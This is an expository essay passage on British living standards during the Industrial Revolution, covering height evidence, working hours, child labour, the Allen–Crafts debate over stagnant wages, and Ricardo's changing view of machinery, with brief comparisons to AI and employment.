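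Adults who were hungry or often ill as children tend to be shorter, so historians use height as a measure of living conditions. Floud, Wachter and Gregory's *Height, Health, and History* (1990) traced the heights of Britons through military and charity records. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists?*, revised the earlier estimates and concluded that average nutrition in Britain got substantially worse between 1740 and 1865, with a partial recovery only for people born between 1805 and 1814.

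Heights began to fall in the 1740s, decades before spinning machines came into wide use, so the loss of spinning work cannot have started the fall, though it may have made it worse for later generations. Cinnirella suggests that enclosure and the decline of cottage industry could partly explain the fall. If so, heights would be direct evidence that displacement damaged people's health. But Cinnirella also finds that the fall fits what is known about food prices and farm wages in the late eighteenth century.

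The height records also don't come from a random sample of the population. The British army relied mostly on volunteers. Suppose men of all sizes enlist in a bad year, and their average height is 168 centimetres. A few years later trade is good, the stronger and taller men find better jobs, and the average recruit is 166 centimetres tall. The recorded average has fallen by two centimetres even though nobody in the country is any shorter. Prison records have the same weakness, because the kind of person who ends up in prison also changes with the economy.

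Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, reviewed more than 150 studies of heights in several countries and found that declines appear mainly in samples of this kind. In another paper, *Caveat Lector*, they tested records of prisoners, freed slaves and college students and found signs of selection in all of them. One way to detect selection is to compare fully grown men who were born in the same year but enlisted in different years. If the later recruits were shorter, a different sort of man must have been joining.

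Davenport mentions another reason for doubt. The average height of conscripts in France and Sweden rose steadily through the nineteenth century, even though childhood deaths rose in both countries around mid-century. Conscription brings in a much wider range of men than voluntary enlistment does, so these records should be less distorted.

Some evidence supports the British military data. Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport (2020), in *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England*, found an unusually complete set of heights for men in Dorset in 1798–99. The married men, who had finished growing, were about as tall on average as older army recruits. That suggests the army's figures were roughly right at that date, but not that they were still right forty years later, so the fall in British heights remains possible but unproven.

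### The longer working year

Few employers recorded their workers' hours, so Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, estimated them from trial records from London and the north of England. Witnesses often said what they were doing when they saw a crime. If people sleep for eight hours, for example, and 45% of witnesses were at work at a random moment in the other sixteen, the average working day is 7 hours and 12 minutes. Voth gave extra weight to times of day when few people reported crimes.

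Voth estimated that men worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. That is a rise of 30% over the whole period, from about 50 hours a week to about 65. Voth gives the most likely increase as 23%, which seems to be the extra 780 hours as a share of the 1830 total. Consumption per person grew by 0.38% a year between 1760 and 1831, but by only about 0.05% a year once Voth subtracted the value of the lost leisure.

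The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Voth had fewer than 200 observations for 1830, and his margin of error for the increase runs from 138 to 1,422 hours. The farm figures are especially uncertain. They rise from 2,311 hours around 1750 to 2,762 in 1830, but the earlier figure comes from 19 witnesses and has a standard error of 455 hours. If farm workers were already working 2,762 hours in 1750, which is within one standard error, the national increase would be 10% instead of 20%, weighting each sector by its share of the workforce.

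The method also tends to overstate working hours because people often witness crimes while working, as when a shopkeeper sees a theft in her shop. *Did women have an industrious revolution?*, a later study that applied a version of Voth's method to women in London, found that leaving out observations closely tied to a crime cut the estimate for the 1750s from 3,070 hours a year to 2,298. This bias has less effect on estimates of change over time if it stayed constant. The study also found that women's paid hours rose by only 3% to 10% between the 1750s and 1830, far less than men's. Voth's samples contained few women, so his figures overstate the increase for the workforce as a whole.

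Machines do not seem to have caused most of the increase in working hours. In Voth's figures, hours in manufacturing fell slightly, from 3,614 a year around 1750 to 3,430 in 1830, while hours in farming, trade and services rose. These are small samples too, and manufacturing included many people who worked by hand. Cotton mills did run long days, because owners who had paid for power looms lost money whenever the looms stopped.

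### Children at work

Children had prepared fibre and spun yarn at home long before there were mills. In *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution*, Humphries (2010) used more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men and concluded that more children worked in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and that they started younger. The increase occurred in traditional trades as well as in the new factories.

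Mechanisation was one cause, because machines that supplied the strength and much of the skill reduced an adult's advantage over a child. Dividing jobs into simple steps had the same effect. In a 2012 article with the same title, Humphries describes the result as a new equilibrium in the early industrial economy. The autobiographies also suggest causes inside the family. Many fathers had died or left, families were large, and mothers depended on what their older children could earn. The loss of hand spinning, which had been one of the few ways a mother could earn money at home, must have made this worse for some of them.

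Men who wrote their life stories were not typical of working people, because they had survived, they could write, and some wrote to explain their politics. The Times Higher Education reviewer regretted that Humphries had chosen another source that favours men, but thought she had confirmed that censuses badly undercount children's work. The autobiographies are probably better evidence of when and why boys started work than of how many children worked nationally, and they contain much less about girls.

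*The expendables* (Gowland, Caffell and colleagues, 2023) examines 154 skeletons from the churchyard at Fewston in North Yorkshire, near a textile mill to which parishes sent orphans and pauper children from London and Hull. An unusually large number had died between the ages of 8 and 20. Chemical traces in their teeth showed that most of the young people tested had grown up elsewhere, many of them probably in London. One boy had the teeth of a 12- to 14-year-old and limb bones the length of a 7- or 8-year-old's. Half of the incomers who could be checked had signs of rickets, compared with two of the 21 local people identified by name. More than half had inflamed sinuses, and 42% had changes to the ribs that suggest lung disease.

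The mill was not responsible for all of this. Some of the damage is in tooth enamel that forms in infancy or before birth, so these children were already in poor health when they arrived. The lung disease fits with breathing fibre dust, but London's smoke could have contributed. The researchers also examined only apprentices who died, and the survivors were probably healthier. Still, the mill took in sick and undernourished children and worked them for long hours. Robert Collyer, who started there at eight, remembered working from six in the morning to eight in the evening, with an hour's break, under an overseer with a leather strap.

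### Independence and factory discipline

E. P. Thompson thought that control over their own work was one of the main things workers lost to factory discipline. *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes weavers who worked at home with their families, set their own pace, and found it humiliating to work under an overseer. In a 1967 essay on time and work discipline, Thompson argued that people who controlled their own work had alternated between bouts of hard labour and idleness. Many kept "Saint Monday", the custom of taking Monday off. Factories needed everyone at the machines at the same time and enforced this with bells, fines and supervision.

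The court records partly support him. In Voth's London data, men were less likely to be working on Mondays than on other days around 1760, but not in 1800. The custom of taking Mondays off seems to have faded before most people worked in factories, so the mills cannot have been the only cause. London women did not take Mondays off even in the 1750s.

Some weavers refused better-paid factory work, which gives an idea of what independence was worth to them. In 1830 a handloom weaver earned about 75 pence a week and a cotton factory worker about 120. A weaver who turned down a factory job at that wage gave up 45 pence a week, so avoiding the factory must have been worth at least that much to him. If his pay then fell to 60 pence and he went into the mill, his recorded pay would double. By his own valuation, he would be at most 15 pence a week better off, and no better off than when he earned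 75 pence at home. Some of the rise in average cotton pay as the hand trade disappeared was therefore payment for giving up something workers valued.

That argument applies only to weavers who had a choice, and many did not, because factory jobs were scarce and went mostly to women and children. By the 1830s a weaver who had to work 14 or 16 hours a day to earn a bare living had little freedom left to protect. The independence Thompson describes had also belonged mostly to the head of the household. A daughter who left work at home under her father for a factory came under an overseer's authority instead, and she may have valued earning her own wage.

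## Did scarce capital, population growth or dear food hold wages down?

Economic historians have three main explanations for why average wages grew so slowly in the early nineteenth century. Allen thinks new technology made capital scarce, so income shifted towards the people who owned capital until they had saved enough to build more of it. Crafts and several others think the population grew so fast that any rise in wages was an achievement. An older explanation is that war, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive. All three concern the average wage, so they can account for only part of what happened to handloom weavers and hand spinners. They also differ on how long a pause in wage growth lasts and what ends it.

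### How Allen's model works

Allen models Britain as a single economy that makes one product from labour, capital and land. Capital means things people had built, such as machinery, houses and canals. Better technology makes workers more effective. If it improves by 10%, 100 workers can do what 110 did before, and Allen counts them as 110 units of "effective labour". He notes that wages cannot keep rising in the long run without this kind of progress, but that such progress also fits Marx's view of machines, since the same output now needs fewer workers.

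Employers pay for labour, capital and land according to what one more unit of each would add to output. When capital is scarce, an extra machine or building adds a lot, so its owner earns a high return.

Allen's model is unusual in assuming that only landowners and capitalists save. He bases this on surviving household budgets, which suggest that workers on average saved nothing. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, a country saves a fixed fraction of its income no matter who receives it. Using data for 1770–1913, Allen estimated that landowners saved 13.8% of their rents and capitalists 19.6% of their profits. At those rates, if national income is 100, with 20 going to rent and 20 to profit, investment comes to about 6.7. If profit rises to 27 and rent stays the same, investment rises to about 8. Investment adds to the capital stock, of which 2.4% wears out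 each year, and the next year's production uses the resulting stock. The division of income therefore affects growth, which in turn affects the division of income.

Technical progress accelerated after 1800. Allen estimates that effective labour per worker grew by 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1801, 1.3% between 1801 and 1830, and 1.4% from 1831 to 1896. His growth figures imply that capital per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830. Capital per unit of effective labour therefore fell by almost 1% a year, or about a quarter over the three decades.

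### Why scarce capital reduced labour's share

The effect of this shortage on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labour and capital with each other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital and the elasticity is 1, producers use about 10% more capital per worker, and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.2, they use only about 2% more capital per worker.

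Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810, at the low end of the range of about 0.2 to 1 that economists estimate for modern economies. Much of the investment went into housing and town infrastructure, and each new urban worker needed some of both, however much they cost. Most trades also had only one practical way of doing the work. In the 1760s weavers in England used much the same looms as weavers in India, although English wages were far higher. The power loom later gave manufacturers a choice, but Allen thinks that few industries had such a choice in this period.

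A low elasticity is consistent with machines replacing weavers because the model counts that replacement as better technology. The elasticity measures only how far employers can swap labour for capital using the technology they already have.

Suppose the elasticity is low, at a constant 0.2, and capital per unit of effective labour falls by 10%. The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share then rises by 52%, because it is multiplied by 0.9 to the power of (0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or −4. If land keeps 20% of income, capital's share rises from 20% to about 27% and labour's falls from 60% to about 53%. Since the wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker, output per worker must rise by 13% just to keep the wage unchanged.

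Suppose better technology makes each worker 11% more effective, but each has the same amount of capital as before. Capital per unit of effective labour then falls by 10%, and output per worker rises by only about 6%. The wage falls by about 6%, because there are in effect more workers competing to use the same buildings and machines.

In the model, capitalists save part of their higher profits, so investment rises and the capital stock grows faster. Once capital grows as fast as effective labour, income shares stop changing and wages rise in line with output. In Allen's data, investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen therefore thinks rising inequality was part of the growth process, because without higher profits there would not have been enough saving to put the new technology to use. That conclusion depends on his assumption that nobody else would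 have saved or lent the money.

### What Allen fitted and what he tested

Allen had GDP estimates for too few dates to estimate the model statistically, so he calibrated it, meaning he chose its numbers to reproduce some known facts. He set labour's share at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, and capital's at 10% and 32%. He then adjusted the pace of technical progress between benchmark years until the model's GDP matched the historical figure at each date.

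The model was therefore bound to match the growth of output and to show labour's share falling between 1770 and 1860. The acceleration after 1800 also came from the data. Allen did not impose the path between the two end dates, so he uses it to test the model. The simulated wage stagnates and then begins to rise at about the right time. The profit rate doubles between 1800 and 1840 and then levels off, as it does in his historical series. The model also follows land rents and the general rise in investment, but it misses two investment surges, in the 1790s and 1840s, that probably came from canal and railway building.

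The end of the pause is the most impressive of these results. Technical progress in the model does not slow down after 1830, so the recovery in wages has to come from the build-up of capital. The years from 1860 to 1913 also test the model, because Allen did not use income shares from those years to set its production side. The model still follows the broad pattern, but with larger errors. Allen attributes these to the opening of the British economy, as cheap foreign grain arrived, investors sent money abroad and millions of people emigrated.

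Allen's test is not quite as clean as he describes. He writes that he used no information about the distribution of income between 1770 and 1860, but he had fitted the savings equation to profit and rent shares that included those years. He also lowered capitalists' saving rate for the 1760s and 1770s to make the simulation fit better. Labour's share is higher in his calibration than in his own historical series, though it falls by a similar amount. The model worked almost as well when he recalibrated it with Clark's more optimistic wages, which suggests that the result does not depend on one wage series, but also that a good fit is weak evidence about which series is right.

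### Removing population growth from the model

Allen also ran the model under different conditions. When he kept technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, the simulated economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he kept the faster progress but removed population growth, the pause disappeared and wages rose with little delay behind output.

A rough calculation from Crafts's figures shows why population mattered so much. Between 1800 and 1830 the capital stock was worth about 1.7 years of national output and grew by 1.7% a year, while the workforce grew by 1.3%. At Allen's rate of wear, Britain must have invested about 7% of its output each year. About 4.1 points of that replaced worn-out capital, 2.2 points equipped the additional workers, and only about 0.7 points raised capital per worker. If the workforce had not been growing, the same investment would have raised capital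 per worker by 1.7% a year, faster than the 1.3% at which Allen thinks technology was improving.

Allen concludes that the pause required both faster technical progress and population growth, and that population growth alone was not enough to cause it. After 1860 the population grew as fast as it had in the first half of the century, but wages kept up with output.

Allen rejects a better-known model that also has two stages. In 1954 the economist W. Arthur Lewis described poor countries in which farming held so many surplus workers that industry could hire as many as it wanted at a subsistence wage, so wages stayed flat until the surplus ran out. Allen objects that only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind, and that British wages were high by international standards. Poor relief also slowed migration to the towns by paying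 men to stay in the countryside.

### The model without a falling labour share

Allen built his model to explain a large fall in labour's share of income and a doubling of the profit rate. Crafts's newer GDP figures show no lasting fall in labour's share. They also show that capital's share of income fell from 25.9% in 1800 to 24.2% in 1830 and the profit rate fell from 15.3% to 14.1%, whereas in Allen's account profits had to rise in those decades to pay for new investment. Capital's share increased later.

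Crafts also estimates slower technical progress than Allen does. His estimate implies that capital per unit of effective labour fell by about 7% between 1800 and 1830, compared with about a quarter on Allen's figures.

The elasticity of 0.2 also depends on these disputed numbers. In Allen's calibration, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rose almost fourfold between 1770 and 1860, while his growth rates imply that capital per unit of effective labour fell by about a third. A constant elasticity of about 0.23 would fit both changes. With Crafts's shares, the ratio rose by 84%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.4 if Allen's other figures are kept. At 0.4, a 10% fall in capital per unit of effective labour would raise the ratio by about 17%, compared with 52% at 0.2.

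Investment did rise, so someone was saving more. With Crafts's shares for 1840, Allen's savings equation gives investment of about 7% of output, well below the 11% Allen reports. With Allen's own shares, it gives about 9%. If Crafts is right, capitalists must have saved a larger part of their profits than Allen estimated, or other people saved too.

Capital could still have been scarce, and Crafts does not argue otherwise. But his figures seem likely to be better than Allen's, and if so, the shortage was much milder than Allen thought and there was less for it to explain.

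### Population growth as the main cause

Crafts finds it more remarkable that wages rose at all. England's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Earlier research found that the pre-industrial economy could absorb growth of a little under 0.5% a year before wages began to fall. By 1820 the population was about 35% larger than it would have been at that rate. In the older economy, each 1% increase in population reduced wages by about 0.7%, so Crafts would have expected wages to fall by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820.

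Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, built a statistical model for the years 1570 to 1850 in which wages depend on population size and an underlying trend, while births and deaths respond to wages. They estimate that before 1760 the population could grow by 0.4% a year without reducing wages, and that afterwards it could grow by 1.5% a year. Actual growth peaked at about 1.5% a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

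Much of that growth had causes other than higher wages. People were marrying younger, and fewer were dying in epidemics, partly because of smallpox vaccination. Crafts and Mills estimate that these changes raised the birth rate and lowered the death rate by about 6 per 1,000 people. They then ran the model without these changes.

| Simulation for 1780–1840 | What happens to real wages |
|---|---|
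| Actual history | Rise by 0.15% a year |
| Industrial economy, without the population shocks | Rise by 1.15% a year |
| Pre-industrial economy, with the population shocks | Fall to 12% of their 1780 level |
| Pre-industrial economy, without the population shocks | Fall to 57% of their 1780 level |

Wages that grow 1.15% a year nearly double over 60 years, while wages that grow 0.15% a year rise by about 9%. Crafts and Mills conclude that population growth held wages back more than labour-saving machines or exploitation did. They do not take the two pre-industrial simulations literally, because people would have married later and more would have died long before wages fell so far.

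The estimate of 1.15% is probably too high. Wages would have nearly doubled in a period when actual output per worker rose by only 38%, so a smaller population would also have had to make each worker far more productive. By Crafts and Mills's account, Allen's simulation removed population growth altogether, and wages in 1840 were still only 46% above their 1780 level. Crafts and Mills removed only the unusual part of the growth and got a much bigger gain. They also leave out any effect of population on invention. A larger population might have encouraged invention by increasing competition, or discouraged it by making labour cheaper and giving inventors less reason to build machines. For these reasons they describe the simulations as reference scenarios, not confident predictions.

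In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) reach a similar conclusion from wages and population in England between 1250 and 1860. When plagues halved the population after 1300, wages rose. When the population recovered, wages fell, because the amount of land was fixed and each additional worker added less to output. By 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed. They used the Black Death to estimate how much population affected wages, and attributed any wage growth that population could not explain to productivity. By their estimates, productivity grew 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Population growth offset much of the early gain, and they prefer this explanation to the idea that most of the gains from technology went to capital.

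But they use Clark's wages for building workers, which stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800. Most of the pause they explain therefore came before the one Allen described, so their result gives only modest support to the idea that population growth held wages down between 1800 and 1840.

Population growth may also explain part of the overcrowding in handloom weaving, where numbers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820. The whole workforce grew by 1.3% a year, or about a fifth over the same period. So about two thirds of the increase in weavers would have happened even if weaving had only kept its share of the workforce. The rest must have come from people who chose the trade or had nowhere else to go.

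### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

The older view is that expensive food held wages down. In 1976 the economic historians Joel Mokyr and N. Eugene Savin argued that poor harvests and the wars with France had raised food prices and stopped real wages from growing. Allen cites Williamson (1990), *The impact of the Corn Laws just prior to repeal*, for the argument that the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until Parliament repealed them in 1846, kept wages down after the wars.

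The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), an essay on whether AI will cause mass unemployment, blames "politicians, not machines" for workers' troubles in the Industrial Revolution. It argues that employers paid workers fairly, judged by the price of what the employers sold, but war and tariffs made food too expensive for workers to benefit. The essay draws on Crafts's distinction between product wages and consumption earnings.

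In Crafts's figures, pay rose by 12.5% relative to the price of British output between 1790 and 1810, but its purchasing power did not rise. Grain cost up to twice as much in some of these war years as it had before. All the main wage series are flat until 1815, so dear food is a good explanation for those years.

The Economist's explanation works less well for the 1820s, when Britain was at peace and the cost of living was falling. Pay rose by 11% relative to the price of output but by only 2% in purchasing power, partly because machines were making cotton cloth much cheaper and workers spent little on it. The machines therefore helped to create the gap that The Economist attributes to politicians.

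The Corn Laws also seem to have had too small an effect to explain why wages lagged. In Crafts's figures for 1840, purchasing power had fallen about 12% behind output per worker since 1770. Bread and flour made up about 30% of workers' spending in Feinstein's index, so their prices alone would have had to fall about 40% to close that gap. Irwin and Chepeliev (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, used a detailed model of the British economy in 1841 to estimate that repeal slightly benefited labourers and capital owners, hurt landowners, and left the country as a whole about as well off as before. Cheaper grain helped, but Britain had to sell its exports for less to pay for it. The duties were heaviest in the years just after 1815 and were already falling in the 1820s, so an estimate for 1841 may understate what they cost workers earlier.

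War also affected which machines people used, so it is harder to blame politicians instead of machines. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, reports research finding that a wartime shortage of workers pushed English farmers to adopt labour-saving technology. Crafts cites separate evidence that the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32 were a response to threshing machines, which had taken away farm labourers' winter work.

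According to the essay, the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment was generally modest. Much of that increase came from population growth, so the rise is weak evidence that new technology created jobs for the people it displaced.

### What ends a pause

If food prices were the main cause, the pause should have ended when food became cheaper. The peace of 1815 fits reasonably well with Clark's series, in which wages begin to grow in the 1810s, but in the other main series growth starts a decade or more later. The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 and the large imports of American grain after 1870 came too late, because wages were already growing steadily by the late 1830s. Allen's model produces rising wages without any of these events, which he takes as a sign that they were incidental.

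If population growth was the main cause of the pause in wage growth, the pause should end when population growth slows or the economy can absorb more people. Crafts and Mills estimate that the population growth the economy could absorb rose from 0.4% to 1.5% a year around 1760. Actual growth stayed below 1.5% except at its peak around 1815, so on this explanation wages could have risen from the 1760s onwards. Crafts's figures fit this only in part, because purchasing power grew by 0.30% a year between 1770 and 1800 but hardly at all from then until 1820. The population was also still growing quickly when wages took off after 1840, so something else must have been raising productivity.

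Crafts instead attributes the pause in wage growth to technology, which improved slowly at first. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% a year from 1830 to 1860, while purchasing power grew by 0.15% and then 1.01% a year. On this reading, there was little growth to share before 1830, and the pause ended when inventions such as the steam engine spread widely enough to raise output per worker substantially.

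In Allen's account, a pause in wage growth ends when enough capital has accumulated, so profits should rise first, then investment, and then wages. Crafts's figures fit the later part of this sequence, with the capital stock growing by 1.7% a year between 1800 and 1830 and 2.9% between 1830 and 1860. But his figures do not show the early rise in profits, and faster technical progress would also have encouraged investment. We therefore cannot tell from the timing of the recovery whether Allen or Crafts is right.

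The difference matters for how long another pause might last. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan apply Allen's account to AI in a Caixin opinion article, *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause happen again?", 2026). They think computing power, electricity and infrastructure are today's scarce capital and are earning high returns. They doubt that the shortage must last for decades, because modern financial markets can raise money faster than nineteenth-century capitalists could. They also note that the equipment loses value quickly, that physical bottlenecks could persist, and that a small number of people own much of the capital.

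Their main reservation is that machinery and labour worked together in Allen's model, while AI can either replace workers or make them more productive. A 10% rise in capital per unit of effective labour reduces capital's share relative to labour's by about a third if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, but raises it by about 5% if the elasticity is 2. In the second case, wages would still rise, but more slowly than output, and the investment that ended the pause in Allen's model would keep reducing labour's share.

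## Did it matter what the machines did and how much power workers had?

Scarce capital, population growth and expensive food explain a good deal, but Acemoglu and Johnson think it also mattered which jobs the machines took over and who decided how to share the gains. In their account, machines that only replace workers can lower wages while output grows, and workers who cannot vote or form unions may gain little even from machines that make them more useful. They build on David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the early nineteenth century, who told Parliament that machinery did not harm workers but changed his mind within about fifteen months.

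### Ricardo's first view

On 16 December 1819 the House of Commons debated a plan by Robert Owen, a reforming mill owner, to settle poor people in villages where they would farm with spades instead of ploughs. Ricardo, a new MP, thought Owen's whole system was mistaken. According to Hansard, he told the House that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour".

He later explained the reasoning behind this view. Suppose an invention lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers lose their jobs. The capital that used to pay them still exists, though, and its owners want to profit from it. People's desire for goods other than food has no limit, so the owners can hire the same workers to make something else. Wages stay the same and stockings get cheaper, so everyone gains.

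Ricardo withdrew this argument in 1821, in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now thought that replacing workers with machines often seriously harmed them. He wrote that workers who believed this were not prejudiced and that their opinion was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy".

### The example in "On Machinery"

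Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and makes other necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000. The other £13,000 is food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers. In an ordinary year they produce necessities worth £15,000. He keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages and consumes the remaining £2,000, a profit of 10% on his capital.

One year the employer has half his workers build a machine. The other half produce £7,500 of necessities, and the finished machine is also worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but he still takes his £2,000 profit, which leaves only £5,500 of necessities to pay workers with.

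| | Ordinary year | Year he builds the machine | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock available for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit he consumes | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

With the machine's help, the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover their own wages and his profit. He has lost nothing, but he now employs 58% fewer people. Ricardo later decided he had been wrong to assume that total output must rise whenever the income of capitalists and landlords rises. Their income comes from what is left after paying wages, which he called the net produce. The number of workers a country can support depends on its total output, or gross produce, which can fall while the net produce holds steady or grows.

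Ricardo still favoured machinery, for three reasons. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, which he expected would soon make up for the original loss. In practice, inventions arrive gradually, so they mostly absorb new savings and do not pull existing capital away from wages. And if Britain discouraged machines, capital would move abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

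The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, Ricardo's friend and follower, was appalled. McCulloch had written in January 1820 that machinery at first lowers wages, but Ricardo had talked him out of it. In March 1821, two months before Ricardo's new edition went on sale, McCulloch published the opposite view. He wrote to Ricardo that June that nobody installs a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods must benefit every class. Ishii (2019) explains in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* that McCulloch gave the fullest version of compensation theory, which holds that falling prices raise people's real incomes, so they buy more, and the extra demand creates work for those who lost it.

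Ricardo answered with another example. A manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard and pays 9,000 of them to his workers, which leaves him 1,000 yards, or £2,000, as profit. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500. If the price falls to £1 10s, his profit is £2,250. Cloth is cheaper and profit is higher, even though he makes 70% less cloth. McCulloch replied that the price would have to rise if so much less cloth reached the market. Ricardo conceded that it might rise a little for a time, but he said demand would fall too, because the workers who had lost their wages could no longer buy food and clothing from other producers.

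McCulloch's doubt seems justified for cotton, the industry that mattered most. British imports of raw cotton grew more than tenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, so machines were not reducing output. Ricardo's example can still hold under narrower conditions. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) reconstructed it with modern production theory and found that it works if, for instance, the machine is useful only on certain farmland and the extra produce ends up as rent. They also calculated that if landlords received at least £8,250 in extra rent and spent it on luxuries made entirely by hand, the new jobs would replace all those lost.

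Economists also disagree about whether Ricardo's chapter concerns machines replacing workers at all. Meacci (2008), in *The Machinery Question*, points out that the jobs would disappear even if the new machine were identical to the old ones, because the capitalist took people away from producing food without saving anything extra. On this reading, workers suffer because the country invests by cutting the supply of goods they live on. Meacci thinks this describes the Soviet Union's early industrialisation better than Britain's. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted Ricardo's case as one of only two in which machinery could lower general wages. The other was a machine that used up more of the goods workers needed than it produced. Ricardo's argument therefore has at least as much in common with Allen's capital shortage as with modern worries about automation.

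### What changed his mind

Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, because the pamphleteer John Barton had put the case against it to him in 1817 without convincing him. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. From 1819 Ricardo sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which heard a great deal about low wages. In August 1819 soldiers broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were calling for parliamentary reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

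The dates fit this only loosely. Ricardo gave his speech defending machinery four months after Peterloo, and Hansard shows that the Commons received petitions about the Manchester meeting on the day he spoke. Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Piero Sraffa's introduction to the standard edition, traces Ricardo's views through his letters. Early in 1820 he was still telling McCulloch that machinery never reduces the demand for labour. That autumn, in notes on a book by the economist Thomas Malthus, he wondered whether replacing men with horses might reduce it. He had apparently not changed his position by 29 November, but Malthus knew by 12 March 1821 that he had.

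Sraffa also quotes the diary of a man named Mallet, who objected to the prevailing view over dinner at Ricardo's house in 1820. Mallet wrote that Ricardo later said this conversation had made him think again. In the chapter, Ricardo cites Barton with approval and does not discuss the weavers. He told McCulloch that his conclusions were as demonstrable as geometry and that he was astonished not to have seen them earlier. Arguments therefore probably changed his mind, though the distress around him may have made him more willing to listen. The end of the war may have mattered too. Freni and Salvadori note that Britain shrank its army and navy after 1815 while the number of poor people grew, and Ricardo wrote in the chapter that discharged soldiers push down wages.

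Ricardo had a chance to apply his new view in May 1823, when handloom weavers from Stockport asked Parliament for a minimum wage and complained about machines. According to Hansard, he agreed that machinery could harm workers, but said his claim was about the working classes generally, not people in one particular manufacture. His theory therefore offered displaced weavers no help. He still would not tolerate a law against machines, because other countries would go on using them, and he advised workers to improve their position through prudence.

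### Tasks that machines take and tasks they create

Modern economists explain the danger differently, because they expect machines to raise total output. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat making anything as a series of separate tasks. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of their work, gives the example of a shirt company, which has to design, knit, keep accounts and sell. The company decides which tasks to give to people and which to machines.

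Suppose producers spend equal amounts on each of 50 tasks, and people do 30 of them. Labour's share of income is then 60%. If machines take over three of those 30 tasks, people do 27 and labour's share falls to 54%.

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If labour's share falls from 60% to 54% while the machines raise output per worker by 10%, the average wage falls by 1% (1.10 × 54 ÷ 60 = 0.99). Output per worker would have to rise by 11% to keep wages level, and a rise of 20% would lift them by 8%. The effect on wages therefore depends largely on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. If they are only slightly cheaper, workers lose the tasks and output barely grows.

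Higher output creates work in two ways. The product gets cheaper, so the industry may sell so much more of it that it needs extra people for the remaining tasks. Customers also save money, which they can spend on other things that people make. Both effects can raise wages, but labour's share of the industry's income still falls.

New tasks differ because they also raise labour's share. Suppose new products and methods create three tasks that people do better than machines, and these replace three tasks that machines used to do. People again do 30 of the 50 tasks. If output per worker is still 10% above its old level, the average wage is now 10% higher too.

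This explanation depends on capital more than it seems to. Acemoglu and Johnson note that employers set pay by what one more worker would add, which can fall even while average output per worker rises. They add that the two move together if output grows in proportion to labor and capital, and if the cost of capital does not rise as employers demand more of it. So machines can normally lower the average wage only if capital is somewhat scarce, as Allen thinks it was. This condition applies only to workers who can move freely between tasks. Someone who can only weave, or who cannot leave her village, loses when a machine takes over her work, however cheap capital is.

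### Spinning, weaving and railways

Spinning machines took over a great deal of work, but they also made it worthwhile to hire far more weavers. On Harley's figures, cheaper yarn alone would have cut the price of a standard piece of cloth by 47% between the early 1780s and the late 1790s. Sales of cloth grew enormously, and for a time weaving still had to be done by hand.

Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that workers stopped resisting spinning machinery after riots in 1779 because growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work. The Hammonds added that many economists of the time took this as a general rule. Acemoglu and Johnson think the same experience shaped Ricardo's first view.

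The idea that displaced spinners found work in weaving fits Lancashire well but the country as a whole poorly. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose by 132,000 between 1788 and 1820, less than a fifth of the 700,000 people who, by Schneider's estimate, had spun for pay around 1770. Many of the new weavers were men. Even if every new weaver had been a former spinner, more than half a million people would still have needed other work. The expansion of weaving helped the average cotton worker far more than it helped displaced spinners.

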